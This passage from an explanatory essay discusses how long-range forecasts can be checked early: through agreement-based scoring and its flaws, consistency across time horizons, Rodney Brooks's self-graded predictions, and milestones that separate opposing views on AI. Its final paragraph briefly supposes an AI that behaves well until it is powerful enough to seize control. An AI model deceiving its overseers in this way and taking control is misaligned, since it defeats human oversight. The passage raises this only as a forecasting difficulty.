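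The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement. On the question about Olympiad gold, the superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%. A forecaster who believed the chance was 50% but expected the other group to say about 2% would have scored best by also saying 2%, even though 50% turned out to be the better forecast. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, a forum post, criticizes long-range tournament forecasts for resembling opinion polls, and this kind of scoring could increase that resemblance.

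Another early test is whether a person's probabilities for different periods fit together. If a risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25 ($1-0.9^5$). Tetlock's forecasters usually raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. The nuclear experts, who were also more accurate, came closest to the implied figures. But a forecaster can be consistent and still start from the wrong number, and the yearly chance of AGI probably isn't constant.

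Long-range forecasts can be checked early if they include intermediate milestones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel up to 2050. After one year, he began grading them in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), leaving the original text unedited. This shows early whether his predictions are going wrong, but he does the grading himself, and accuracy about 2025 may be weak evidence of accuracy about 2050.

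A milestone is most useful when people who disagree about the long run also disagree about how likely the milestone is. Suppose one side gives it a 60% chance and the other 50%. If it happens, someone who began with equal confidence in both sides should be only about 55% confident in the first. If the two sides had said 50% and 10%, she should be about 83% confident in the first. Tetlock and colleagues therefore want opposing camps to design tests together and say beforehand how far each result would change their minds.

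Such tests may be hard to find for AI. Sempere notes that MIRI's discussions with other researchers in late 2021 didn't lead to many large bets, even though they disagreed deeply about where AI was heading. Someone who expects AI to behave well until it is powerful enough to take control may make much the same predictions for the next few years as someone who expects no disaster.
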